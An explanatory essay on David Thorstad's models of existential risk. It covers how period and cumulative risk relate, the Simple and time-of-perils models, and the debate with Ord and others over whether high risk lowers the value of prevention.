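# Period risk and cumulative risk in David Thorstad's models of existential risk

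## What period risk and cumulative risk measure

Period risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe in one stretch of time, usually a century, given that humanity has survived to the start of it. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one such catastrophe over a long span, which may run to thousands or millions of centuries. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad uses the distinction to argue that reducing existential risk often does not do more good when the risk is greater. He holds that if the risk is high in every century, reducing it in this one may be worth less than it would be in a safer world.

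Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk* defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Thorstad's journal article *High risk, low reward* begins with a thought experiment of Derek Parfit's that explains why philosophers treat such risks as a separate class. Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of the world's people with a war that kills everyone. He thought the second was many times worse because it also rules out all the people who would have lived later.

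Longtermists hold that effects on the far future matter most in many of today's most important choices, and they usually defend this view using expected values. The expected value of an action is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added together. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives, for example, has an expected value of a thousand lives. If the future could hold trillions of lives, even a tiny improvement in the odds of reaching it looks better than most things a donor could do for people alive now. Thorstad calls the resulting view the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomically high expected value.

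People often resist that thesis by denying that it is good to create additional happy people, or by refusing to let tiny probabilities of huge gains settle a decision. Thorstad sets these objections aside "to meet the pessimist on her own turf". He accepts the longtermist's use of expected value and the view that more good lives make for a better world, and disputes only how the expected value is calculated.

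### Converting one risk into the other

To survive ten centuries humanity has to survive each of them in turn. If the period risk is r in every century, the chance of getting through one century is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through N of them is (1 − r) multiplied by itself N times. Cumulative risk is whatever is left over, which gives the formula in Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*:

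cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N

At 20% a century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the cumulative risk is about 89%. At 1% a century it is about 10%. Simply adding up the centuries works well enough for the lower figure but would give an impossible 200% for the higher one, because a catastrophe in the third century can only happen to a humanity that came through the first two. Over longer spans even small risks mount up:

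| Risk per century | Over 10 centuries | Over 100 centuries | Over 1,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The formula can also convert the risk over a long span into a risk per century. Michael Aird, who compiled a database of published risk estimates in 2020, lists the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30% risk of human extinction over the next five centuries. Aird converts this to about 6.9% per century. The conversion is correct only if the risk is the same in all five centuries, and Leslie's estimate gives no reason to assume this. All 30% could fall in the first century, or in the last. When the risk varies, the cumulative risk is one minus the product of each century's chance of survival, so many different sequences of period risks produce the same cumulative risk.

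A century is not a uniquely natural unit for measuring risk, since a risk of 20% a century is itself a cumulative risk, built up from about 0.22% a year. Thorstad uses centuries because people alive today can do something about the risk in their own century and perhaps in the next few, but very little about the risk a thousand centuries from now. This affects how to interpret some famous estimates of the value of prevention, including Bostrom's, which refer to cumulative risk over as much as a billion years.

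### What a cut in risk is worth

"Cutting the risk by 10%" can mean a relative or an absolute reduction. A relative reduction removes a fraction of the risk, so a 10% relative cut takes 20% down to 18%, and 1% down to 0.9%. An absolute reduction subtracts percentage points, so a one-point cut takes 20% down to 19%. The same relative cut is therefore twenty times as large in absolute terms when the risk starts at 20% as when it starts at 1%.

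Which of the two makes for a fair comparison depends on how hard the cuts are to achieve, which the arithmetic doesn't show. Thorstad points out that halving a risk of 20% may well be harder than halving a risk of 2%. If so, it would be odd to treat the two halvings as equal achievements. On the other hand, a world at 20% may have easy precautions that nobody has taken yet.

Both kinds of reduction go into one simple identity, on which the whole debate relies. Suppose the chance of catastrophe this century is r. If the catastrophe happens, humanity is extinct and there is no further value. If it does not, humanity gets this century and whatever follows. Call the expected value of all that F, for the future if this century is survived. Looking ahead from today, the expected value of the future is then (1 − r) × F. Now let somebody lower this century's risk by an absolute amount d and leave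 every later century as it was. The chance of survival rises by d, the expected value becomes (1 − r + d) × F, and the difference between the two is

value of the cut = d × F

The value of reducing this century's risk is the absolute size of the reduction times F, the expected value of the future if humanity survives this century. If the risk is r and it falls by a fraction f, the absolute reduction is f × r and its value is f × r × F.

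F is the expected value of humanity's future after it survives this century. It already accounts for the risks of later centuries, so it can be far smaller than the value of the best future available. Higher risk therefore does not necessarily make prevention more valuable. If only this century's risk is higher, a 10% relative cut is worth more because it removes more percentage points, but if the risk is higher in every century, F is also smaller. Thorstad's case that high risk makes prevention less valuable depends on how far the smaller F offsets the larger cut.

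Thorstad offered a medical comparison in *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. A 34-year-old with cancer can choose between an unpleasant treatment with a 50% chance of success and a couple of years in hospice care. The treatment is clearly worth trying because success could bring a long life. A 95-year-old with the same odds has much less reason to accept, since surviving the cancer would only lead to another dangerous year or two. The treatment improves the chance of survival equally in both cases, and only F differs. In Thorstad's view, a humanity that faced a 15% or 20% risk of extinction in this century and in each of the next two would be more like a patient of 85. The comparison illustrates the identity well, but it assumes a point that longtermists will contest. A person's danger of dying rises with age, but it is an open question whether humanity's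 danger rises, falls or stays level.

The identity also depends on treating every existential catastrophe as extinction. Thorstad does so throughout, partly because many of the estimates he discusses do the same and partly because the models would otherwise be much messier. If some value D remained after a catastrophe, say in a permanent dictatorship, a cut in risk would be worth d × (F − D). Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that the main point should still hold: a high risk of extinction lowers the value of nearly everything we do for the long-term future, including preventing other disasters.

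An invented example, not one of Thorstad's, shows how much the timing of risk can matter. In it, the cumulative risk is 50% over ten centuries, each century that humanity survives is worth v, and nothing after the tenth counts. If the risk is spread evenly, it is about 6.7% a century, and F is about 7.5v, because even if humanity survives this century, it may not survive all of the other nine. A 10% relative cut in this century's risk lowers it by 0.67 of a percentage point and is worth 0.05v.

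If the whole 50% falls in the first century and the others carry no risk, F is the full 10v. The same 10% relative cut then removes five percentage points of risk and is worth 0.5v, ten times as much as before. If the whole 50% falls in the tenth century instead, this century has no risk to cut and the effort is worth nothing. Someone who knew only that cumulative risk was 50% could not tell these cases apart.

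Most of the tenfold gap comes from the size of the cut, and only a little from the size of the future. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 0.075v if the risk is spread evenly and 0.1v if it all falls at the start. The difference in F is small here only because the example stops after ten centuries. If the future could last a million centuries, humanity could expect to survive for all of them if it faced no further risk, but for only about fifteen if it faced a 6.7% risk in each. The size of the future would then matter far more than the size of the cut.

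### What "existential risk pessimism" covers

Thorstad calls the view that existential risk is very high "existential risk pessimism", and uses 20% as an illustrative figure. Three estimates are usually cited in support of it. In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe at one in six. A survey at a conference in Oxford produced a median estimate of 19% for human extinction before 2100. In 2003, the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century, though a collapse of civilisation need not involve extinction.

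None of these estimates is precise. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, described their poll of the conference participants as informal and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out non-responses, some of which may have meant a probability of zero. Ord warned that each estimate in the book could easily be three times too high or too low, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reasonably objects that even the order of magnitude may be in doubt on a subject like this. Aird's list also includes lower estimates, such as 1% for this century from the philosopher William MacAskill and a median of 1% for extinction by 2100 from users of the forecasting site Metaculus. The list comes with a warning that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers.

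The span of time that the estimates cover matters more for Thorstad's argument. In an interview for Oxford Alumni's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Ord described his one in six as the chance that humanity fails to make it through the coming century. The conference survey asked about disasters before 2100. Neither estimate covers the twenty-third century or any later one.

Thorstad's definitions of pessimism have varied on whether it concerns risk this century or risk per century. Both the 2022 working paper and the journal article define it as the view that risk is very high "this century", then immediately introduce a model in which the risk is the same in every century. *High Risk, Low Reward*, a guest post for an Oxford ethics blog, instead defines it as the claim that "per-century levels of existential risk are very high", directly after citing the same three estimates.

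When Thorstad presented the argument on an online forum, again with the per-century wording, a reader objected that the people behind these estimates probably did not believe in an average risk of 20% a century. Thorstad agreed that the wording was "a bit misleading", because taken literally it was inconsistent with the view, held by many of the supposed pessimists, that risk is high now and will soon fall. Thorstad explained that an early draft had defined pessimism by this century's risk alone, which meant repeating the assumption of constant risk throughout the first half of the paper. Readers complained that the prose was clumsy and that they could guess the solution before they reached it. Thorstad changed the definition, and other readers complained about the new one. The objector suggested presenting constant high risk as a hypothesis somebody might hold, without attributing it to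 Ord or anyone else.

That suggestion seems right, because each reading of pessimism supplies only half of what Thorstad's argument needs. If pessimism is about this century, the cited estimates support it, but it doesn't constrain F. If it is about every century, F is small, but the estimates are no evidence for it. Thorstad replied in the same exchange that one could take the paper's conclusion to be that pessimists should probably expect risk to fall. On that reading, pessimists need to explain why risk will not stay at its current level, and the argument works even if nobody believes that risk is constant.

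Ord's estimates, at least, imply that the risk per century will fall. Aird's database also records Ord's estimate that humanity has about a one-in-two chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and fulfilling its potential. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of survival would drop below one half in the fourth century and keep falling towards zero. For both of Ord's numbers to hold, if humanity survives the next hundred years, its total risk from then on can be no more than about 40%.

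## Thorstad's case that high risk makes prevention less valuable

Ord's two estimates imply that risk per century will fall. Thorstad first assumes instead that it will stay constant, and calculates the value of reducing this century's risk. That value is far too small to support the astronomical value thesis. Thorstad then changes the assumptions one at a time in the longtermist's favour, still granting the longtermist's ethics and use of expected value, to see which change could make prevention astronomically valuable in a world at 20% risk.

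### The Simple Model

What Thorstad calls the Simple Model has three assumptions. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century carries the same existential risk, r. Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. Each century adds v if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the world is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

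At a risk of 0.1% this comes to 999v. At 20% it is only 4v, and almost half of that comes from this century and the next two. The sum has infinitely many terms, but the later ones add little because humanity is very unlikely to survive that long if risk stays high.

The value of a cut is its absolute size times F, the expected value of the future if humanity survives this century. A humanity that survives has had one century worth v and then faces the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Added together, these make F equal to v/r. A relative cut of f lowers the risk by f × r, so

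value of a relative cut = f × r × v/r = fv

Because r cancels out, the value of a proportional cut in this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving the risk is worth half of v whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing it completely is worth only v, because the risk returns to its old level in the next century. With absolute cuts, higher risk makes prevention less valuable. A cut of d is worth d × v/r, so cutting 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2% but only 0.005v when it is 20%.

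*High risk, low reward* illustrates how far this value is from astronomical with an action that lowers this century's risk by a trillionth. On the Simple Model, the action is worth a trillionth of v. If v is ten billion lives, that is a hundredth of one life, and lifting several people out of poverty might well do more good.

Prevention can still be very valuable on this model. By the same count, a 1% relative cut would be worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad accepts that some efforts may be so cost-effective that their benefits to people alive today alone justify them. But the model rules out multiplying those benefits by millions of future centuries.

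Constant risk has the same effect as a discount rate, since humanity is less likely to reach each later century. Thorstad suggests that some critics of longtermism could rely on this effect alone, without claiming that later lives matter less simply because they are later. Many philosophers find that claim hard to defend.

The core of this argument is older than Thorstad's papers. Ord's *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) described a simple model on which the value of reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming". Sittler's *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018) expanded on a draft of Ord's paper and explained the choice to model cuts as a fraction of existing risk. Each percentage point of risk is harder to remove when few remain. Low risk therefore means a longer future to protect but a smaller absolute cut for the same effort, and the two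 effects cancel. Ord concluded that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes."

Thorstad cites Sittler under the name Thomas Adamczewski, and the working paper uses the term "Ord-Adamczewski model". In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk and credits it to Ord, Thorstad and Adamczewski. But Adamczewski says the core model is entirely Ord's.

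In an online reply to a later paper by Thorstad, Ord pointed out that *The Precipice* had already made "broadly the same point" that high risk per period makes prevention less valuable. The book describes this as counterintuitive, because people who think the risk is low usually treat that as a reason not to work on it.

### Growing value and lasting cuts

Future centuries may well be better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives, so Thorstad lets the value of a century grow over time. The tenth century is worth 10v under linear growth, 100v under quadratic growth, and 1,000v under cubic growth. The table shows the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk in each case, and the formula for a relative cut of any size f.

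| Growth in value | Formula | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fv | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | fv/r | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | fv(2 − r)/r^2 | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | fv(r^2 − 6r + 6)/r^3 | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth makes prevention more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger when the risk is low. The most valuable centuries come late, and humanity will probably not survive to reach them if the risk is 20%. At 20% risk, the same relative reduction in risk is worth a hundred times less than at 0.2% under linear growth, about 11,000 times less under quadratic growth and over a million times less under cubic growth.

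Thorstad regards even cubic growth as optimistic. It would fit a civilisation that settled planets in every direction at a constant speed for many centuries, but the demographic models Thorstad trusts most project a shrinking population. Any delay in starting the expansion would also reduce the figures in the bottom row.

Sittler shows that exponential population growth can cancel out the risk of extinction, which could overcome the problem completely. If the risk is 20% a century, growth of 25% a century is enough, or about 0.22% a year. The world's population more than tripled in the last century, so this rate is not high. With this growth, each later century has the same expected value, and the sum over all of them is infinite.

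The difficulty is that the growth must never stop, and Sittler notes that known physics rules this out. Thorstad gives the example of average income, which would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries if it started at $12,000 and grew by 2.1% a year.

Neither objection rules out a short burst of growth. All of Thorstad's polynomial models start slowly, and the small figures at 20% depend on this. If every century after this one were worth a million times as much as this one, and the risk stayed at 20% throughout, a 10% relative cut would be worth about 80,000v. At a risk of 0.2%, it would be worth about 100,000v, so pessimism about risk makes little difference. A millionfold leap within a century is a very strong assumption, but if it were true, prevention could be astronomically valuable without any fall in risk.

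Another way to help the longtermist is to let today's actions reduce risk in later centuries too. On the Simple Model, removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth N times v, so ten centuries of perfect safety are worth 10v. A relative cut of f in every century, for ever, is worth

f/(1 − f) × v/r

At 20% risk a century, a permanent 10% cut, to 18%, is worth 5v/9 because it lengthens humanity's expected future from 4 centuries to about 4.6. Even a permanent 90% cut is worth only 45v, because a risk of 2% a century still leaves an expected future of 49 centuries.

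The value given by this formula grows without bound as f approaches 100%. Thorstad replies that nobody has proposed a way to eliminate existential risk for all time, and doubts that institutions founded today could still be reducing it in millions of years. Ord is more hopeful about lasting effects. Sittler quotes his suggestions that some lessons of nuclear arms control might transfer to future risks, and that stable institutions for dealing with risks as they arise could be useful for a long time. But to make prevention worth around a thousand centuries at 20% risk, such measures would have to end the dangerous period, cutting the risk by about 99.5%, to 0.1% a century, and keeping it there.

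### The time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is high expect something like this to happen anyway. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations that discover science, quickly gain the power to destroy themselves, and either learn to limit that power or perish. Thorstad takes the phrase "time of perils" from Sagan and builds a model in which the danger is temporary. Humanity faces a high risk r for N centuries, counting this one. If it survives them all, the risk drops to a much lower level p and stays there. From then on the Simple Model applies at the lower risk, so the future after the perils has an expected value of S = v(1 − p)/p. A relative cut of f in this century's risk is now worth

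fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

The part before the plus sign is the expected gain during the perilous centuries. It is always less than fv, so it cannot be astronomical. The part after the plus sign, which Thorstad calls the "crucial factor", is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety. The cut raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Humanity receives S only if it also survives the other N − 1 perilous centuries, which it does with probability (1 − r)^(N − 1).

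With a risk of 20% during the perils, a 10% relative cut is worth the following:

| Post-peril risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

The text of both papers gives the figure of 160 for a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but according to their tables and the formula, that figure corresponds to a risk of 0.01%.

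Cutting this century's risk has very high value only if the post-peril risk is very low, because the post-peril risk determines how long the safe future lasts. Even if risk fell from 20% to 1% per century after the perilous period, the cut would be worth less than two centuries of value. Its value grows without limit as the post-peril risk approaches zero. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after two perilous centuries, the same cut would be worth about 16,000v, even without any growth in value.

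The perilous period also has to be short. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries, but only about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty. If the period lasts fifty centuries, even the safest future in the table adds almost nothing to the value of reducing risk today.

The journal version illustrates this with two cases. In the first, you have a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but if you survive you will probably have a long and happy life. It makes sense to spend a great deal on getting through the weekend. In the second, you face the same daily risk for a year. You are almost certain to die whatever you do about today's risk, so you would do better to make your remaining time as happy as possible. Thorstad thinks a long time of perils would put humanity closer to the second case.

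Of the changes Thorstad tries, only the assumption that risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there makes prevention astronomically valuable while this century's risk remains at 20%. He doubts that risk will fall this way.

### When higher risk makes prevention more valuable

The time of perils model also limits the claim that pessimism lowers the value of prevention. Thorstad puts that claim most strongly in the blog version of *High risk, low reward*, where he says that someone who thinks existential risk is "now 100 times greater" than he does should be 100 times less enthusiastic about reducing it. His calculation assumes linear growth and constant risk, so it applies to people who disagree about the risk in every century, although the word "now" suggests that they disagree about the present.

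The conclusion can be reversed if two people disagree only about this century's risk. If the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, then F, the expected value of the future if we survive this century, is 1,000v, where v is the value of one century. This holds however dangerous this century is. A 10% relative cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.2v if that risk is 0.2%, and 20v if it is 20%. Someone who thinks the present risk is a hundred times greater should therefore value the same relative cut a hundred times more.

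When the perils last longer, a higher r makes the cut larger but also makes humanity less likely to survive the perilous centuries that follow. One reader of the argument's online version differentiated the crucial factor to find which effect is larger. The factor rises with r as long as the perilous period, N, is shorter than 1/r centuries. That limit is about five centuries at a risk of 20% and about six at Ord's one in six. The limit for the cut's total value is slightly different because that value includes the gain during the perils, but this gain hardly matters when the later future is very valuable.

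With two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, for example, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth about 2v if the perilous risk is 2% and 16v if it is 20%, so pessimism about both centuries makes prevention eight times as valuable. With ten perilous centuries, the crucial factor is greatest at a risk of 10%. Sittler had worked through this case, with the risk falling to 0.1% after a thousand years, and found that halving this century's risk would add 19.5 centuries to humanity's expected future. A 10% cut would add about 3.9 centuries, worth 3.9v. If the perilous risk is 20% instead, the same cut is worth only 2.8v, as in Thorstad's table, so greater pessimism lowers the value of prevention in this case.

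In this model, a higher perilous risk never makes an absolute cut more valuable. The cut's value depends only on F, which a higher perilous risk leaves unchanged if the perils end with this century and reduces if they last longer. With two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, a one-percentage-point cut is worth 9.8v when the perilous risk is 2% and 8v when it is 20%. The choice between relative and absolute cuts matters even more here than in the Simple Model, because it can determine whether pessimism about risk strengthens or weakens the case for prevention.

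Thorstad also suggests that many people have unknowingly been arguing for the other side. Sceptics who say that existential risk is low to show that prevention is unimportant would actually be supporting the case for its importance. This is true only if they mean that the risk is low in every century, not just this one.

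## Whether small cuts in cumulative risk conceal huge cuts in period risk

Estimating the value of reducing this century's risk requires an assumption about the risk in later centuries. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that this assumption is hidden in some well-known estimates. He argues that longtermists use cumulative risk where they should use period risk, ignore background risk (the existential risk from all sources other than the one they want to reduce), and overestimate how many people will live in the future. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where Thorstad wrote the paper, lists it as published in *Ethics* in 2024 without the word "Three" in its title.

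### Bostrom's hundred million lives

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, that allows 10^16 future lives. Bostrom calls this his most conservative estimate, since it leaves out space settlement and minds run on computers. He concludes that reducing existential risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point", or 10^-8, is worth at least a hundred million lives, since 10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8.

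Thorstad replies that this multiplication works only if the cut adds 10^-8 to the chance that all those people get to live. The risk being cut must therefore be the cumulative risk over a billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk is the same in every century, even a 10^-8 chance of surviving that long requires a period risk of about 1.8 in a million per century. (The working paper gives 1.6, which doesn't affect the argument.) A risk of 1.8 in a million is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the pessimist's 20%, so a tiny cut in cumulative risk may require an enormous cut in period risk. In a blog version of the argument, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad grants that Bostrom's estimate is not strictly false but calls it "badly misleading". Thorstad also objects that people alive today have little control over cumulative risk, because it depends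 on the risk in distant centuries.

The hundred-thousandfold fall in period risk depends on how much risk humanity starts with. One reader of the blog post thought that humanity already had a better than 10^-8 chance of surviving for a billion years, and asked whether that meant the job was done. Thorstad answered that this was a fairly strong claim about risk per century, and that Bostrom needed to cut cumulative risk by a further 10^-8 from its current level, which would be hard in any case. But if the chance of survival were already 1%, adding another 10^-8 would mean lowering the risk in each century by only about one part in five million, and the difficulty would lie in sustaining that reduction for ten million centuries.

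Gaining a hundred million lives doesn't require cutting risk to 1.8 in a million per century. At that level, humanity could expect to last more than 500,000 centuries, which at a billion lives per century is about five million times the gain Bostrom claimed. It is fairer to keep the risk at 20% in all later centuries and calculate how far this century's risk would have to fall to gain a hundred million lives. On the Simple Model, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk adds an expected tenth of a century, or a hundred million lives. This century's risk would therefore have to fall from 20% to 18%, a cut two million times larger than Bostrom's.

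### What the intervention has to achieve

When Thorstad shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord replied in the comments. He accepted that surviving for a billion years requires a very low risk per period, averaging about one in a billion per year, and doubted that Bostrom would disagree. But he objected that the intervention does not have to lower risk that far itself, as long as there is some chance that risk will fall that far for other reasons. The intervention then helps humanity survive until it does.

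Ord pointed to the nautilus, a shelled relative of the squid whose family has survived for about 500 million years, as evidence that such low risks occur. No complex species has lasted a billion years, but complex life has not existed that long. The comparison shows that very low risks are possible, though it is weak evidence that humanity will reach them. A family survives as long as any one of its species does, and the nautilus is an exceptional case picked from many. Even at ten times the risk Ord had in mind, about one family in 150 would last 500 million years. In addition, Bostrom expects most of the existential risk in the foreseeable future to come from human technology, and the nautilus created no such risk for itself.

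Ord agreed that thinking in terms of risk per period is often useful and could provide a "sanity check", which he thought Bostrom's estimate passed. He also objected to the word "mistakes", because Thorstad accepts the same expected-value calculation as Bostrom and disputes only its assumptions about risk and population.

Both positions can be tested with the identity from the first section, in which cutting this century's risk by d is worth d × F. Suppose that if humanity survives this century, it has a probability p of being safe for the rest of Bostrom's billion years, and that otherwise the risk stays at 20% a century. F is then 10^16 lives with probability p, and five billion lives (five centuries' worth) with probability 1 − p.

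| Chance p of a safe future | Lives gained by cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 | Cut in this century's risk needed to gain 10^8 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 million | 0.000001 percentage points |
| 1% | 1 million | 0.0001 percentage points |
| One in a million | 150 | 0.67 percentage points |
| Zero | 50 | 2 percentage points |

Ord is right that the intervention only has to lower risk in this century. In every row it does so by the same tiny amount, and any later safety has other causes. This also answers much of Thorstad's complaint about control. People can reduce cumulative risk over a billion years by acting only on their own century, but the reduction is proportional to p. At p = 1%, a cut of one percentage point this century lowers cumulative risk by about a hundredth of a point. If the risk is certain to stay at 20%, removing all of this century's risk leaves cumulative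 risk practically unchanged.

Thorstad is right that Bostrom assumes a safe future, since the cut is worth the full hundred million lives only when p is 100%. Ord suggested that a chance of about one in a million that risk falls far enough would be enough for Bostrom's modelling to work. With 10^16 lives at stake, that chance makes the cut worth 150 lives, three times its value in a permanently dangerous world but far less than a hundred million. Ord's own best guess was much higher, and *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of Thorstad, suggests 5% or 10%. At 5%, the cut would be worth five million lives.

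A larger future could make up for a smaller p. Bostrom also estimates 10^52 future lives, mostly of minds on computers, but gives this figure only a 1% chance of being correct. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) relies on numbers of this size in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. The blogger assumes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys humanity first. Together these assumptions make prevention a hundred times less valuable, which hardly matters when the starting figure has dozens of zeros.

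One reader replied to Bentham's Bulldog that this changes the argument for longtermism. In the familiar version, dangerous technology threatens a vast number of future people, so we should make it safer. The revised version also requires the premise that some technology, if people use it well, could remove nearly all the remaining risk. The reader thought many people, including funders, would find the revised version much less attractive. The objection seems fair, because someone can accept that pandemics and nuclear weapons are dangerous without believing that anything will ever make humanity safe for a billion years.

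### The price of a life-year in biosecurity

Thorstad's second charge concerns a cost-effectiveness estimate. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) asked whether it would be worth spending money to prevent human extinction from engineered diseases. They considered a $250 billion programme that reduces the risk by a relative 1%. They assumed that if humanity survives, ten billion people will be alive at any time for the next million years, which makes 10^16 life-years.

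Millett and Snyder-Beattie also needed an estimate of the risk itself, and they used three rough methods to get one. The highest estimate comes from the 2008 Oxford conference survey, whose participants gave a median 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic before 2100. The other two methods give much lower risks. One starts from the danger of laboratory accidents and deliberate misuse in research on pandemic viruses, and the other extrapolates from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie described all three estimates as initial guesses.

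If the biological risk is 2% per century, the programme lowers it to 1.98%, an absolute cut of 0.0002. Multiplying this cut by 10^16 gives two trillion life-years, at $0.125 each. Thorstad changes this calculation in two steps.

The first step adds background risk. Thorstad supposes that the total existential risk is 20% in every century, with 18 percentage points coming from sources that the programme does not affect. Humanity can then expect to survive for about four more centuries instead of ten thousand. The programme lowers the total risk from 20% to 19.98%. Even if this reduction is permanent, it lengthens the expected future by only about half a year, or five billion life-years, and each life-year now costs $50.

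In the second step, the programme reduces biological risk only in this century. The cut is still 0.0002, and F is five centuries, or five trillion life-years. Their product is one billion life-years, which raises the cost to $250 per life-year.

Thorstad compares these costs with those of the best global health charities, which save a life-year for about $100. The programme is cheaper than the charities at $50 per life-year but more expensive at $250. A government that values a life-year at tens of thousands of dollars would still find $250 cheap. With the lower estimates of biological risk, however, Thorstad's two steps raise the cost to between $35,000 and $3.1 million per life-year.

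The two steps overlap. Millett and Snyder-Beattie multiplied the whole future by a single century's cut in risk, so their calculation is d × F with a very large F. Thorstad instead reads their estimate as reducing biological risk in every century, and presents the second step as correcting that. Replacing their million safe years with a future at 20% risk raises the price from $0.125 to $250 in one step. The intermediate figure of $50 arises only because Thorstad first assumes that the programme works for ever.

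The increase also comes less from background risk than from assuming that the biological risk recurs in every century. If biological risk stayed at 2% a century and there were no other existential risk, F would be fifty centuries and a life-year would cost $25. Recurrence alone therefore multiplies the cost by 200, and the other 18 points of risk multiply it by only a further ten. Thorstad makes a related complaint in a footnote, that riskier futures contain fewer expected lives, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie should not have estimated the risk and the size of the future separately. Ord said he was much more intrigued by this point and would have liked Thorstad to develop it.

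Ord saw little difference between the second "mistake" and the first. He agreed that persistently high risk would reduce the benefit of prevention from "overwhelming" to "just 'large'", close to its benefit to people already alive. But he thought it reasonable to assume that humanity would last as long as a typical species, and more contentious to assume that risk would stay high. Another reader asked him why, and suggested that this was the main point of disagreement.

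Ord added that uncertainty about the eventual level of risk tends to increase the expected length of the future. A 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus, 500 million years, would by itself give an expected future of 1.25 million years, more than the million assumed. Even if humanity faced 20% risk per century in the other 399 cases, a life-year would then cost about $0.10, slightly less than in the original estimate. Matching the $100 benchmark would require only about a 1 in 1,300 chance of surviving for the million years, if risk otherwise stayed at 20% per century.

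In this example, the future is short in 399 cases out of 400, and nearly all the expected value comes from the remaining one. Ord thought critics should focus on this weakness. He suggested that the published estimates may be roughly right as averages but still a poor guide to action, because some people doubt that we should compare such prospects by their averages at all, an objection that Thorstad had set aside.

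### Keeping risk low for many generations

Thorstad and Ord agree that a long future requires later generations to keep risk low once an earlier one has reduced it. Thorstad describes this as a problem of coordination between generations. To show how much harm one generation can do, he imagines that humanity aims for an average risk of one in a million per century, but the present generation runs a risk of one in ten. The next hundred thousand generations would have to run no risk to bring the average back down to the target. Humanity's chance of surviving that whole period would be about 90%, the same as if every generation had met the target.

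Thorstad gives several reasons to expect that later generations will not cooperate. Reaching such low risk may require large sacrifices, if it is possible at all. Each generation would have to make these sacrifices itself, while most of the benefits would go to people who live later. People are often impatient and only moderately altruistic, and nobody can monitor or punish descendants who take more risk than they should.

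Ord called this part of the paper "very good" and said that many people, including some who work on existential risk, neglect the need to keep risk down. In *The Precipice* he proposes a constitution for humanity that would commit each generation to a diminishing share of a finite risk budget. The shares have to diminish because even a small constant risk eventually adds up to near-certain catastrophe. For example, if the first generation allowed itself a 1% risk and each later generation allowed itself half the risk of the one before, the total risk over all time would stay below 2%.

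Later generations would still need to obey such a constitution, and Thorstad asks what today's generation may do to bind people who had no say in the agreement.

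## Whether risk per century will fall, and how confident one must be

An earlier generation has to bring risk down before later ones can keep it low. Pessimists usually think existential risk is high because technology has recently given humanity new ways to destroy itself. Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward* that future technology will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects risk to fall has to explain how humanity will learn to manage dangerous technology faster than it invents more.

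### Reasons to expect a fall

Sagan thought the danger arose because humanity was gaining power faster than wisdom. Ord develops this idea by treating humanity as a single agent in its youth, which could acquire virtues such as patience and unity even if individual people stayed much as they are. Thorstad objects that neither explains why these virtues should grow soon, or how far they would reduce risk. A country with 5% of the world's population, for example, might take existential risk twenty times more seriously if it acted on behalf of everyone. Even if this reduced risk by the same factor, which nobody has shown, a risk of 20% per century would fall only to 1%, which is still too high for prevention to have astronomical value in Thorstad's model. As for patience, voters would probably reject a government much more patient than themselves.

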